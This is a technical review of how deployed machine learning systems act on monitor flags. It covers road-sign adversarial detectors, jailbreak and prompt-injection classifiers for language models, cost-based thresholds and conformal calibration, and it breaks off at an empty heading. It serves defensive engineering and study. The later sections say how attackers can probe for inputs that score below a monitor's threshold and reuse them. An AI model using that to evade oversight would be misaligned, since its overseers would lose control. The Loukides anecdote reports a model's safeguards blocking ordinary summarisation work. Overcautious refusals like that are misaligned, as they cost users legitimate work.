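# Acting on flagged inputs in deployed machine learning systems: thresholds, user notices, fallbacks and the cost of false alarms

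## From a suspicious score to an action

Deployed machine learning models receive inputs that nobody tested them on, including some from people who want to misuse them or make them fail. Many operators therefore run a second component, called a monitor, beside the model. The monitor scores each input, each output, or the two together, and raises a flag when the score crosses a set threshold. The flag triggers a remedial action, which may be a notice to the user, a second check, a switch to a simpler way of operating, or a full stop. Automated cars and language model services both use this kind of setup. A monitor that screens a language model's traffic is usually called a classifier.

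Researchers have put far more work into scoring suspicious inputs than into deciding how to act on them. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reviewed monitors for cars, drones and robots. They found that in most studies the monitor only raises a flag, and researchers do not investigate what the system should do next.

### An altered speed limit sign

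In November 2019 Harman International Industries, a maker of car electronics and audio equipment, filed *Defending Machine Learning Systems from Adversarial Attacks* (Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a patent application that covers every step from input to action. The US patent office published the application in May 2021 and granted the patent, under the same title (2024), in February 2024. The application works through an example with a traffic sign.

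A car's camera captures an 80 mph speed limit sign. Somebody has added a few strokes of colour to the sign, too slight for a person to notice, and the car's recognition model outputs "30 mph". The monitor receives the image and the label and computes an adversarial score, which measures how poorly the image fits the training images labelled "30 mph". The score crosses the threshold, so the system flags the image. It can then alert the user, ask the user to classify the sign, or look the sign up in another source. The inventors suggest using crowdsourced information from a service such as Google Maps. Without a flag, the label would have gone to the software that controls the car.

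The pairing matters because the image on its own may look like any other picture of a road sign. A picture that closely resembles an 80 mph sign is odd when its label is "30 mph". The check also has to come early. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception output in vision-based vehicles and robots feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a misread sign can trigger a braking command before anyone has seen the mistake.

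Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai and colleagues offer two ways to make the score. One is neural fingerprinting, which Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, had introduced. The monitor makes perhaps 100 copies of the image and changes each copy slightly, adding between 0 and 5 to some of the pixel values on a scale that runs to 255. Engineers pick these changes at random once, before training, and keep them fixed from then on. During training a fingerprinting model learns how its output ought to shift under each change, for each class of sign. In service the monitor applies the same changes to the new image and takes the average gap between the shifts it observes and the shifts it expects for the predicted class:

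D = (1/N) Σ ‖observed shift under change i − expected shift under change i‖

N is the number of preset changes. A small D means the image behaves like a genuine member of its class. Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on standard collections of small images and reported an AUROC of 98 to 100%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. They also built an attack that fools their own detector when the attacker knows the fingerprints. Harman's inventors partly address this by placing the fingerprints in a separate module with no outside interface.

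The other score uses a surrogate, a second and possibly smaller model that does the same job as the main one. A neural network computes internal numbers about its input, called features, on the way to an answer. Engineers record how the surrogate's features usually spread out for each class of sign. When a new image arrives, the monitor scores it by how far its surrogate features lie from the usual spread for the label that the main model gave. The altered sign's features should be close to those of the 80 mph signs and far from those of the 30 mph signs, but only if the strokes of colour do not mislead the surrogate in the same way as the main model. That is far from certain, since Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite stickers on traffic signs as attacks that carry over from one model architecture to another.

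In the filing, the inventors leave the two hardest choices, the threshold and the remedial action, to whoever builds the product. They call the threshold "predefined" but give no method for setting it, and they write that the remedial action will generally depend on the use. Such breadth is normal in a patent, but an engineer cannot build from it. At 80 mph a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it travels more than 100 metres while a driver takes three seconds to answer a question about a sign. A map lookup avoids the question but needs a connection and an up-to-date map. The inventors also give no figure for how often their monitor would flag a sign that nobody had touched, so nobody can tell whether drivers would put up with the false alarms.

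### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 images of speed limit signs, and somebody has altered the sign in 100 of them. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Untouched signs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 90%. The ten altered signs it does not flag are misses. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless input, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are on attacks, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two in three of this monitor's flags are therefore false alarms, and the proportion would be higher if attacks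 were rarer.

A false alarm rate needs a unit, such as per image or per trip. If a trip passes fifty untouched signs and the monitor scores one image of each, a 2% false alarm rate per image produces an average of one false alarm per trip. A monitor that scored every frame of the video would have many more chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold that flags more of the altered signs will usually flag more of the untouched ones too, so moving the threshold does not remove the problem.

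Researchers call the catch rate recall or the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. They often fix one and report the other. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that their monitor catches 95% of harmful prompts, and report the share of safe prompts it flags at that setting. Ferreira and colleagues also list the reverse measure, which is the catch rate when the threshold lets 95% of valid inputs through. The two measures are easy to confuse because both have "95" in their abbreviated names.

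### What a flag can mean

Somebody deliberately added the strokes of colour to the sign so that the model would get it wrong. A monitor may also flag an input because it is unlike the data the model was trained on, even when nobody intended harm. The usual term for this is out-of-distribution input. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a driving model whose training categories do not include dogs, so it has no correct answer available when a dog crosses the road. They also mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and used on people in winter clothes, and a truck lying on its side.

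In language model services, the monitor is mostly used to detect requests for harmful help, such as assistance with a fraud. The model may be able to answer these requests well, and the operator wants to prevent it from doing so. Some users making these requests also try to manipulate the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals.

The same machinery can serve all these purposes because each comes down to one computation: turn the input into features, measure how far they lie from some stored reference, and compare the distance with a threshold. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a design for a language model guardrail, has the same form as Harman's second score. It measures the distance from a prompt's features f(x) to the average features μ of each known class, safe and unsafe:

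d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how training prompts ordinarily vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The guardrail flags a prompt that is too far from even the nearer of the two classes. This flag means that the prompt is unfamiliar, not necessarily harmful, since a typical harmful prompt would be close to the unsafe average and would not trigger this flag.

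Ganguly and colleagues instead treat distance from ordinary prompts as a sign of a potential threat, arguing that attacks must depart from typical language to work. Their monitor learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything far from them. When set to catch 95% of the harmful examples in OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive text, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the harmful examples came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the team's own collection, so the monitor may partly be detecting differences between the two sources rather than harm.

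This kind of confusion can be severe. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) retests JailDAM, a detector for models that take both images and text, which was trained only on harmless inputs. On a simplified version of its original test, JailDAM had a precision of 0.949. Adding harmless inputs from unfamiliar domains, including medical images with questions, lowered its precision to 0.569, while its catch rate barely changed (0.976 to 0.945). Part of the fall in precision could come simply from having more harmless inputs to flag. But AUROC does not depend on the proportion of harmless inputs, and it also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706, because the detector was mistaking unfamiliar inputs for malicious ones.

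They propose measuring an input's distance from known harmless examples and from known malicious ones, then scoring the difference. Applied to JailDAM on a harder benchmark, this raised the AUROC from 78.9 to 91.5% and the share of attacks caught from about 71 to 93%. The false alarm rate fell only from 27.1 to 24.4% of harmless inputs. The approach also needs examples of attacks to learn from. The researchers' own detectors, built on the same idea, failed on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns until training included five to ten examples of them. A monitor trained only on normal inputs will therefore tend to flag harmless inputs that are new to it, and training it on attacks as well may still leave it unable to catch new kinds.

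The operator's response should depend on which of these things triggered the flag. If somebody has tampered with a speed limit sign, the driver is the victim, so it makes sense to warn the driver and look up the true limit in a source the attacker has not touched. If an object falls outside the model's categories, the same model may not be able to produce a better estimate, and Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on finding one. If the flag concerns a harmful request, the user is the suspect, so asking the user to confirm the classification would be pointless.

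Ferreira and colleagues would judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, because unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. This seems right for road signs, but it does not work for harmful requests, where a monitor may need to block a correct output.

### The range of actions

Remedial actions run from those that leave normal operation alone to those that end it.

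1. The system logs the input and carries on. Developers can label the stored inputs later and retrain the model on them, which helps future cars and does nothing for the one on the road.
2. The system checks again, using a backup sensor, a map or a second model. It may also settle for a coarser answer: Ferreira and colleagues suggest "vehicle" when the model cannot tell a car from a truck.
3. The system notifies the user and keeps operating.
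4. The system hands the decision over to a person. The driver classifies the sign or takes the wheel, or a reviewer reads the exchange.
5. The system degrades to a fallback, a more cautious or less capable way of operating. A car slows down or switches to a simpler controller; a language model service may pass the request to a weaker model.
6. The system stops or blocks. The car brakes to a halt, or the service refuses to answer.

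The actions are ordered by how much useful operation each one gives up, not by how safe it is. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway and that handing control to a driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for machines that act in the physical world, gives similar examples for robots. A fixed robot arm can often just stop, but a balancing robot may fall, and a robot holding something hot may first have to put it down. The framework also requires detection and response to finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable, which rules out a slow second check in some situations, however accurate it is.

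Systems can also combine actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, treats withholding a command, choosing a fallback and later checking whether the task can continue as separate steps. In the road sign example, the car might withhold the 30 mph reading from the speed controller, keep to the previous limit and consult a map. This works well if somebody has tampered with the sign, but if the flag is a false alarm and the sign marks the edge of a village, the car enters the village at 80.

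## Pricing misses and false alarms

Ignoring the 30 mph reading is right only if somebody altered the sign, and the car cannot detect whether anyone did. Its designers can still work out how likely an attack must be for acting to produce a smaller average loss than carrying on. To do this they need C_FA, the loss from acting on a harmless input, and C_miss, the loss that acting on a real attack avoids.

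### From two prices to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an input is an attack, given its score. A system that acts loses C_FA whenever the input was harmless, so its average loss is (1 − p) × C_FA. A system that carries on loses C_miss whenever the input was an attack, for an average of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

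If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should act once an attack is more likely than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to a probability of 1 in 10,001, so the system should act on many signs that are almost certainly untouched.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. C_FA is the cost of acting on a harmless input minus the cost of leaving it alone. C_miss is the cost of leaving an attack alone minus the cost of acting on it. Only the ratio of the two affects the decision, so a designer who cannot express either in money may still be able to use the rule by judging that a miss is, say, a thousand times worse than a false alarm.

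Many monitors output a score that is not a probability. To convert it, designers need to know how common a score s is among attacks and among harmless inputs. The likelihood ratio L(s) is its frequency among attacks divided by its frequency among harmless inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack given the score are L(s) times the odds beforehand, which are b / (1 − b) for a base rate b. The rule for acting becomes

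L(s) > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

If one input in a million is an attack and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act only on scores that are at least about 100 times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation of this rule. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rates and the severity of each error matter only in combination. When attacks are rare, making them a tenth as common raises the threshold as much as making each miss a tenth as bad.

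The base rate also matters when developers train a monitor on data that is half attacks. If such a monitor reports a 99% probability of attack, the likelihood ratio is 99. At a base rate of one in a million, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 10,100, which is just too low to justify acting. Elkan proved the general formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It assumes that only the number of attacks changes, not what they look like.

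### What goes into the prices

C_miss is usually less than the full harm of a successful attack, because some attacks fail anyway and some remedial actions prevent only part of the damage. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures how often attacks succeed for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. For two production detectors, 39 to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37 to 46% of the caught ones. A designer facing similar attacks might therefore set C_miss at about 0.4 times the harm of a successful attack. But there is no reason to lower it further by assuming that detectors mostly miss weak attacks.

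The harm a false alarm does depends on what the remedial action takes away. Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, describes a tool he built on Anthropic's Claude to summarise the day's articles from about a dozen technology news sites. After a couple of months of daily use, the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it as possible cybersecurity work. He edited the tool's description of the sites, and the tool then ran in a new session, but the old session answered every request with the same error. He lost everything the model had built up in that session, a much greater loss than one refused request. He got his explanation of what triggered the flag from Claude, so it is less reliable than his account of what he lost.

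*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends expressing false alarms as blocked tasks. The paper is about agents, language models that carry out tasks using software tools, and a detector may screen every tool output. Suppose a task involves 20 tool outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one flag ends the task. Then the detector blocks about 18% of harmless tasks. An operator who estimated the loss from the 1% rate alone would badly underestimate it.

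The harm from some errors also varies from one input to the next. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which he counts as a $20 loss, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A car could likewise use a lower threshold for a sign outside a school than for one on an empty road.

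He also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. A lender might count the lost profit on a good customer as a cost of refusing the loan, then count the same profit as a gain from approving it. That doubles C_FA, so the lender refuses too few loans. An operator of a language model service could make the same mistake by counting the value of an answered request twice.

### A million road signs

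Suppose one speed limit sign in a million has been altered. For illustration, say a miss causes a loss of 10,000 units and a false alarm causes a loss of 1. Without a monitor, one attack succeeds per million signs, for a loss of 10,000 units.

A monitor that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of signs can cost more than it saves. If one sign in a million is attacked, a missed attack costs 10,000 and a false alarm costs 1, then over a million signs the monitor's misses cost 500 on average and its roughly 10,000 false alarms cost 10,000. The total is about 10,500, compared with 10,000 without the monitor.

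If a higher threshold lowers the catch rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, misses cost 2,000 units and false alarms about 1,000, for a total of about 3,000. This less sensitive setting is better because going from 80% to 95% catches only another 0.15 attacks per million signs, which saves 1,500 units, and adds about 9,000 false alarms, which cost 9,000.

The likelihood ratio explains this result. Only the more sensitive setting flags a further 15% of altered signs and 0.9% of untouched ones. These extra flags are about 17 times as common among altered signs, which is below the ratio of 100 needed to justify acting on them. The signs flagged by both settings include 80% of altered signs and 0.1% of untouched ones, a ratio of 800, so acting on those flags is well justified.

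The answer changes with the base rate. The table gives approximate losses per million signs, assuming the catch and false alarm rates stay the same.

| Altered signs per million | No monitor | 80% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 95% caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,500 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 21,000 | 15,000 |
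| 100 | 1,000,000 | 201,000 | 60,000 |

The 80% setting is the cheapest of the three options when the base rate is between one altered sign in eight million and six per million. Above that range the more sensitive setting is cheaper, and below it having no monitor is cheapest. Because the range is so wide, a designer who knew the base rate only to within a factor of ten could still often choose correctly.

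The result also depends on the cost of a false alarm. At one altered sign per million, the 80% setting saves 8,000 units by preventing attacks and causes about 1,000 false alarms, so it stops being worthwhile once a false alarm costs more than 8 units. A remedial action that can itself cause an accident, such as hard braking in traffic, could easily raise the average cost above that.

### The base-rate argument

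Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used similar arithmetic to question the prospects of software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records.

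In Axelsson's example, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66% if its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% if the rate is 1 in 1,000. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and at the higher rate the site's security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day for at most two real ones. The catch rate matters far less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false alarm rate only reduces precision from 66% to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

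He then compared his target with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though some of the systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target. The traffic figures were his own assumptions. He also had no experiments on how security officers respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants. Those studies suggested that most people would stop believing an alarm well before half its alerts were false.

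Monitors for language models have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of several prompt-injection detectors at different base rates. The better of two listed detectors has a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack. With the same detector and threshold, precision drops to 0.431 when one input in a hundred is an attack and to 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

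*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of agent runs are hijacked and the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of them, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the harmless runs that the researchers class as hard, so a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless inputs used to calculate it.

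However, a monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the road sign example, only about one flag in 1,250 is correct at the 80% setting, but the monitor still saves 7,000 units per million signs because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. Axelsson demands high precision because a person has to investigate each alert. That reason applies to a driver who sees warnings, but much less to a car that checks a map without alerting anyone.

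The opposite mistake is to ignore all flags because most are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that this makes the detector worthless, while acting on every signal is expensive. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator waits after a signal before deciding what to do.

### Overruling the classifier

A false alarm can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) at the security company Symantec studied systems that use an adversarial detector to reverse a classifier's decisions. The ROC curve in the title plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The team called an input "turbid" if the classifier gets it wrong and "clear" if it gets it right.

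Most experiments on adversarial detection arguably measure the wrong thing. Every successful adversarial input is by definition turbid, meaning difficult for the classifier, while ordinary test data contains few turbid inputs. A detector can therefore appear to recognise attacks when it is only recognising turbid inputs. The intent behind an input probably can't be measured from its numerical values.

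Their theoretical example uses a single score s, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The true class is the sign of s after adding some random noise, and the classifier predicts the sign of s. No other rule would do better, and it is right 93% of the time. The researchers then build the best possible turbidity detector for an environment where half of all inputs are turbid. It flags every score between about −2.6 and 2.6.

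In normal conditions, reversing the classifier's decision on every flagged input reduces accuracy from 93% to 79%. Errors are more common among flagged inputs than among the rest, but the classifier still gets about three in four flagged inputs right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reversing a decision only makes sense when it is more likely wrong than right, which never happens in this example. The detector's base rate is also wrong here, since it is set to 50% turbid inputs when the true share is 7%.

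The team saw the same effect with a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network separated the digit 1 from all other digits in 2,400 ordinary images, and the team reversed its decision whenever the score fell in a band around the boundary. The false alarm rate rose almost tenfold. The direction matches the theory, but the exact multiple is not very informative because the network had made only two errors on these images before the reversals.

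During a sustained attack, however, reversing decisions can help. If half of all inputs are turbid, the original classifier in the theoretical example is right only half the time, and reversing its decisions in the right range of scores improves its accuracy. The same method recovered some of the lost performance of the digit network and a malware detector. But it needs up-to-date estimates of how each class is scoring, and in cybersecurity the correct labels may take anywhere from less than a second to several days to arrive.

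Echauz and colleagues claim that protecting a classifier against isolated adversarial inputs is a misguided goal. Their result is too narrow to support that claim, because it covers a detector that overrules the classifier without any new information. A flag that makes the car check a map would add information. Their warning does apply to the simplest design, in which the system automatically replaces a flagged "30 mph" reading with some other speed limit.

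### Refusing to classify

A system can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of reversing it. The standard rule for this comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As stated in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), the classifier should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining.

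For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule with two thresholds. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, with c below one half, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and refuses in between. With c = 0.2, it refuses whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. It does not need an exact probability outside that range, since 88% and 96% both lead to "yes".

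Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, which attacks tend to distort. Echauz and colleagues note that a classifier can be highly confident about an adversarial input. The expected loss of accepting the label then looks small, so the rule accepts it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

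A monitor can supply the missing doubt. Suppose the classifier has an ordinary error probability e, the monitor gives a probability p that the sign has been altered, and an altered sign always produces a wrong label. The total probability of a wrong label is

p + (1 − p) × e

If e is 2% and p is 10%, this comes to 11.8%. With a refusal cost of 0.1, the classifier on its own would accept the label, but with the monitor's estimate included it would refuse.

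### Several actions need several thresholds

A car can do more than accept or refuse a label. Each action causes some loss of its own and leaves some of the harm in place, so one threshold cannot be right for all of them. The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss at the current probability of attack.

Suppose an altered sign causes 10,000 units of harm if the car carries on. Each action in the table does some harm of its own, whether or not the sign is altered, and doesn't prevent all the harm from an altered sign. The figures are again illustrative.

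| Action | Cost each time | Harm left if the sign is altered | Cheapest when the probability of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 | below 1 in 60,000 |
| Consult a map | 0.1 | 4,000 | 1 in 60,000 to 3 in 10,000 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 |
| Stop | 100 | 0 | above about 1 in 10 |

The threshold between two neighbouring actions is the extra harm the stronger action causes divided by the extra harm it prevents. Moving from the map to slowing down causes another 0.9 units of harm and prevents another 3,000, so the threshold is 0.9 / 3,000, or 3 in 10,000. The car should therefore respond to low scores with actions that do little harm and are easy to undo, and keep more harmful actions for high scores.

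Some actions are never the best choice. Suppose asking the driver to classify the sign causes 2 units of distraction and leaves 3,000 units of harm. Slowing down is better whether or not the sign is altered, so the car should not ask at any score. Elkan calls such an option dominated, and a designer can remove it before setting any thresholds.

At a base rate of one in a million, a likelihood ratio of about 17 justifies consulting a map, while stopping requires a ratio of about 110,000. A single image is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, so the car would need more evidence before it stopped.

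The right action also depends on what the system detects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for another moving vehicle. Stopping for every object would be simpler but would have a large availability cost, which is the useful operation a system loses to its own interventions.

### When the prices or the base rate are unknown

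Many designers cannot agree on a price for a miss and have little idea how often attacks will come. The usual alternative is the Neyman-Pearson approach, in which the designer fixes the highest tolerable false alarm rate and then looks for the rule that catches the most attacks within that limit. Efendi and colleagues present the proof that the best rule again flags inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. The false alarm limit determines the cutoff, instead of the prices and the base rate.

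The limit often comes from a judgement about what users or operators will tolerate. *PromptShield* (2025) tests an existing prompt-injection detector that catches 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold, and doubts that any model provider would want to deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. Franc and colleagues describe two related options for systems that can refuse to answer: the designer can set a maximum loss on the answers given and answer as many inputs as possible, or set the share of inputs to answer and minimise the loss on them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. These options help when the two harms are measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay.

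Fixing a false alarm rate still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. A designer of the road sign monitor might choose a limit of 1% because it sounds strict, which gives the 95% catch rate. With one altered sign per million, that setting is better than the 80% one only if a miss is at least 60,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who thinks the ratio is closer to 10,000 would do better with a lower limit.

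The false alarm limit also depends on the harmless data used to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on a curated set of prompts. At that threshold, one detector on the Llama-2 model flagged 20 to 24% of harmless prompts from real users.

A single catch rate can also obscure large differences between attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks and found that, in some cases, a detector with a high AUROC caught few attacks from a particular family once they held false alarms to a low rate. An attacker who discovers such a family can keep using it, and the average catch rate will then be a poor guide to how many attacks get through. The catch rate also doesn't account for harm. In *Confidently Wrong*, the two production detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks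 that went on to succeed. An operator who fixes the false alarm rate therefore still needs to check which attacks the monitor misses and how much damage each kind can do.

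## Setting the threshold from data

Once an operator has chosen a limit for false alarms, based on either prices or what users will tolerate, they can set the threshold using only harmless inputs. This helps because attacks are scarce and new ones may not resemble earlier ones. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that take both images and text, and calibrates it on clean images for this reason. The procedure has five steps.

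1. Collect harmless inputs from real use. As Tehabsim and colleagues found, a threshold set on curated prompts can raise far more false alarms on prompts from real users.
2. Score the inputs with the exact version of the monitor that will go into service, including any smoothing over time.
3. Take a high quantile of the scores as the threshold. For a limit of 2%, this is the score that 98% of the harmless inputs do not exceed.
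4. Run the monitor on held-out traffic, which played no part in choosing the threshold, and log the flags without acting on them.
5. Connect the flags to a remedial action only if the false alarm rate on the held-out traffic is acceptable.

Held-out traffic matters because a threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares a detector's scores on normal and attack samples and recommends a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. In that range, the detector flagged 155 normal samples (3.98%) and missed no attacks. These figures appear to come from the same samples used to choose the range, so the detector may do worse in deployment. The method also requires realistic attack samples.

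### How many examples the rule needs

A quantile from a small sample can be far from the true one. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error rates to predictions, adjusts for the size of the sample. An operator with n harmless scores and a false alarm limit a sorts the scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags only inputs that score above the threshold. Its average false alarm rate is then at most a, provided that new harmless inputs are exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the old and new inputs is equally likely.

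To prove this, suppose the new input is exchangeable with the n old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top n + 1 − k places, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1). The choice of k keeps this probability at or below a. Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer.

A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 harmless inputs. With 999, k is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With 998, k is 998.001 rounded up to 999, but the sample has no 999th score. An operator with fewer than 999 examples can guarantee the 0.1% limit only by never flagging anything.

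The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample can give a false alarm rate above the limit. With 999 examples and a limit of 0.1%, there is about a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is more than twice the limit. With 9,999 examples, the chance is about 0.5%. The sparse autoencoder paper claims that its quantile keeps the share of flagged clean images within the chosen limit, but this is certain only for the images used to compute the quantile.

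The held-out test needs a large sample too. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, a monitor would flag none of 3,000 independent harmless inputs about 5% of the time, so an operator needs about 3,000 such inputs with no flags to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors language model agents and automated driving, uses a threshold at which it raised no false alarms on safe runs. That result is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate if it comes from 10,000 runs than if it comes from ten.

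Real traffic also contains attacks that nobody has labelled, and a few of them can push the threshold too high. With 9,999 inputs and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the sample includes ten attacks that score above everything else, the threshold will be the weakest attack's score, and the monitor will let similar attacks through. Somebody should therefore read the highest-scoring inputs before setting the threshold, which is a small job because the other inputs hardly affect the threshold. They should remove attacks but keep strange, harmless inputs, since these will also appear in deployment.

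### Calibrating on known failures

An operator who cares more about misses than false alarms can set the threshold from past failures instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate warning systems for drivers and robots on known unsafe situations. Suppose higher scores mean more danger and the operator has scores for m past failures. For a miss limit ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (m + 1)ε rounded down, and the monitor flags anything that scores at least that high. If a new failure is exchangeable with the old ones, the chance of missing it is at most ε.

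With m failures for calibration, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1 / (m + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 failures and a 1% limit needs 99. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights of a small drone, enough for a limit of about 3.8%. A competing method had to reserve ten of the 25 for calibration, so its lowest possible limit was about 9%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated on 50 unsafe runs at a time and tested on 500 others, and the measured miss rate stayed below the limit.

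Luo and colleagues can offer guarantees from such small numbers because they guarantee something weaker than a low miss rate for a fixed monitor. Each new failure has a low chance of going unflagged, but the misses may come together. Thirty cases are too few to prove that a fixed monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures, because one that misses 5% would still catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. Luo and colleagues argue that the weaker guarantee is good enough for a driver who will face at most one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many cars could go without a warning at once. On two sets of real driving data, they found little correlation between misses.

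The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score makes false alarms more common. Luo and colleagues report false alarm rates below 1% in many of their tests. An operator who wants to limit both false alarms and missed failures can calculate one threshold from harmless inputs and another from failures. If the threshold from harmless inputs is lower, any value between the two satisfies both limits. If it is higher, no threshold satisfies both, and the operator needs a better score or a looser limit.

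*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares the conformal threshold with one that maximises the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and catch rate. The F1 score is convenient, but it fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms regardless of how serious each one is.

Neither guarantee covers an attacker who chooses inputs in response to the monitor. The attacker looks for inputs that score below the threshold, so the new attacks are not exchangeable with those used for calibration. Someone who finds one input that gets through can send it repeatedly, and the monitor will miss it every time, even if its calibrated miss rate is 1%. The false alarm guarantee can still hold for ordinary users, because the attacker does not change what those users send, but it does not ensure that the monitor catches any attacks.

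### Frames, hours, exchanges and sessions

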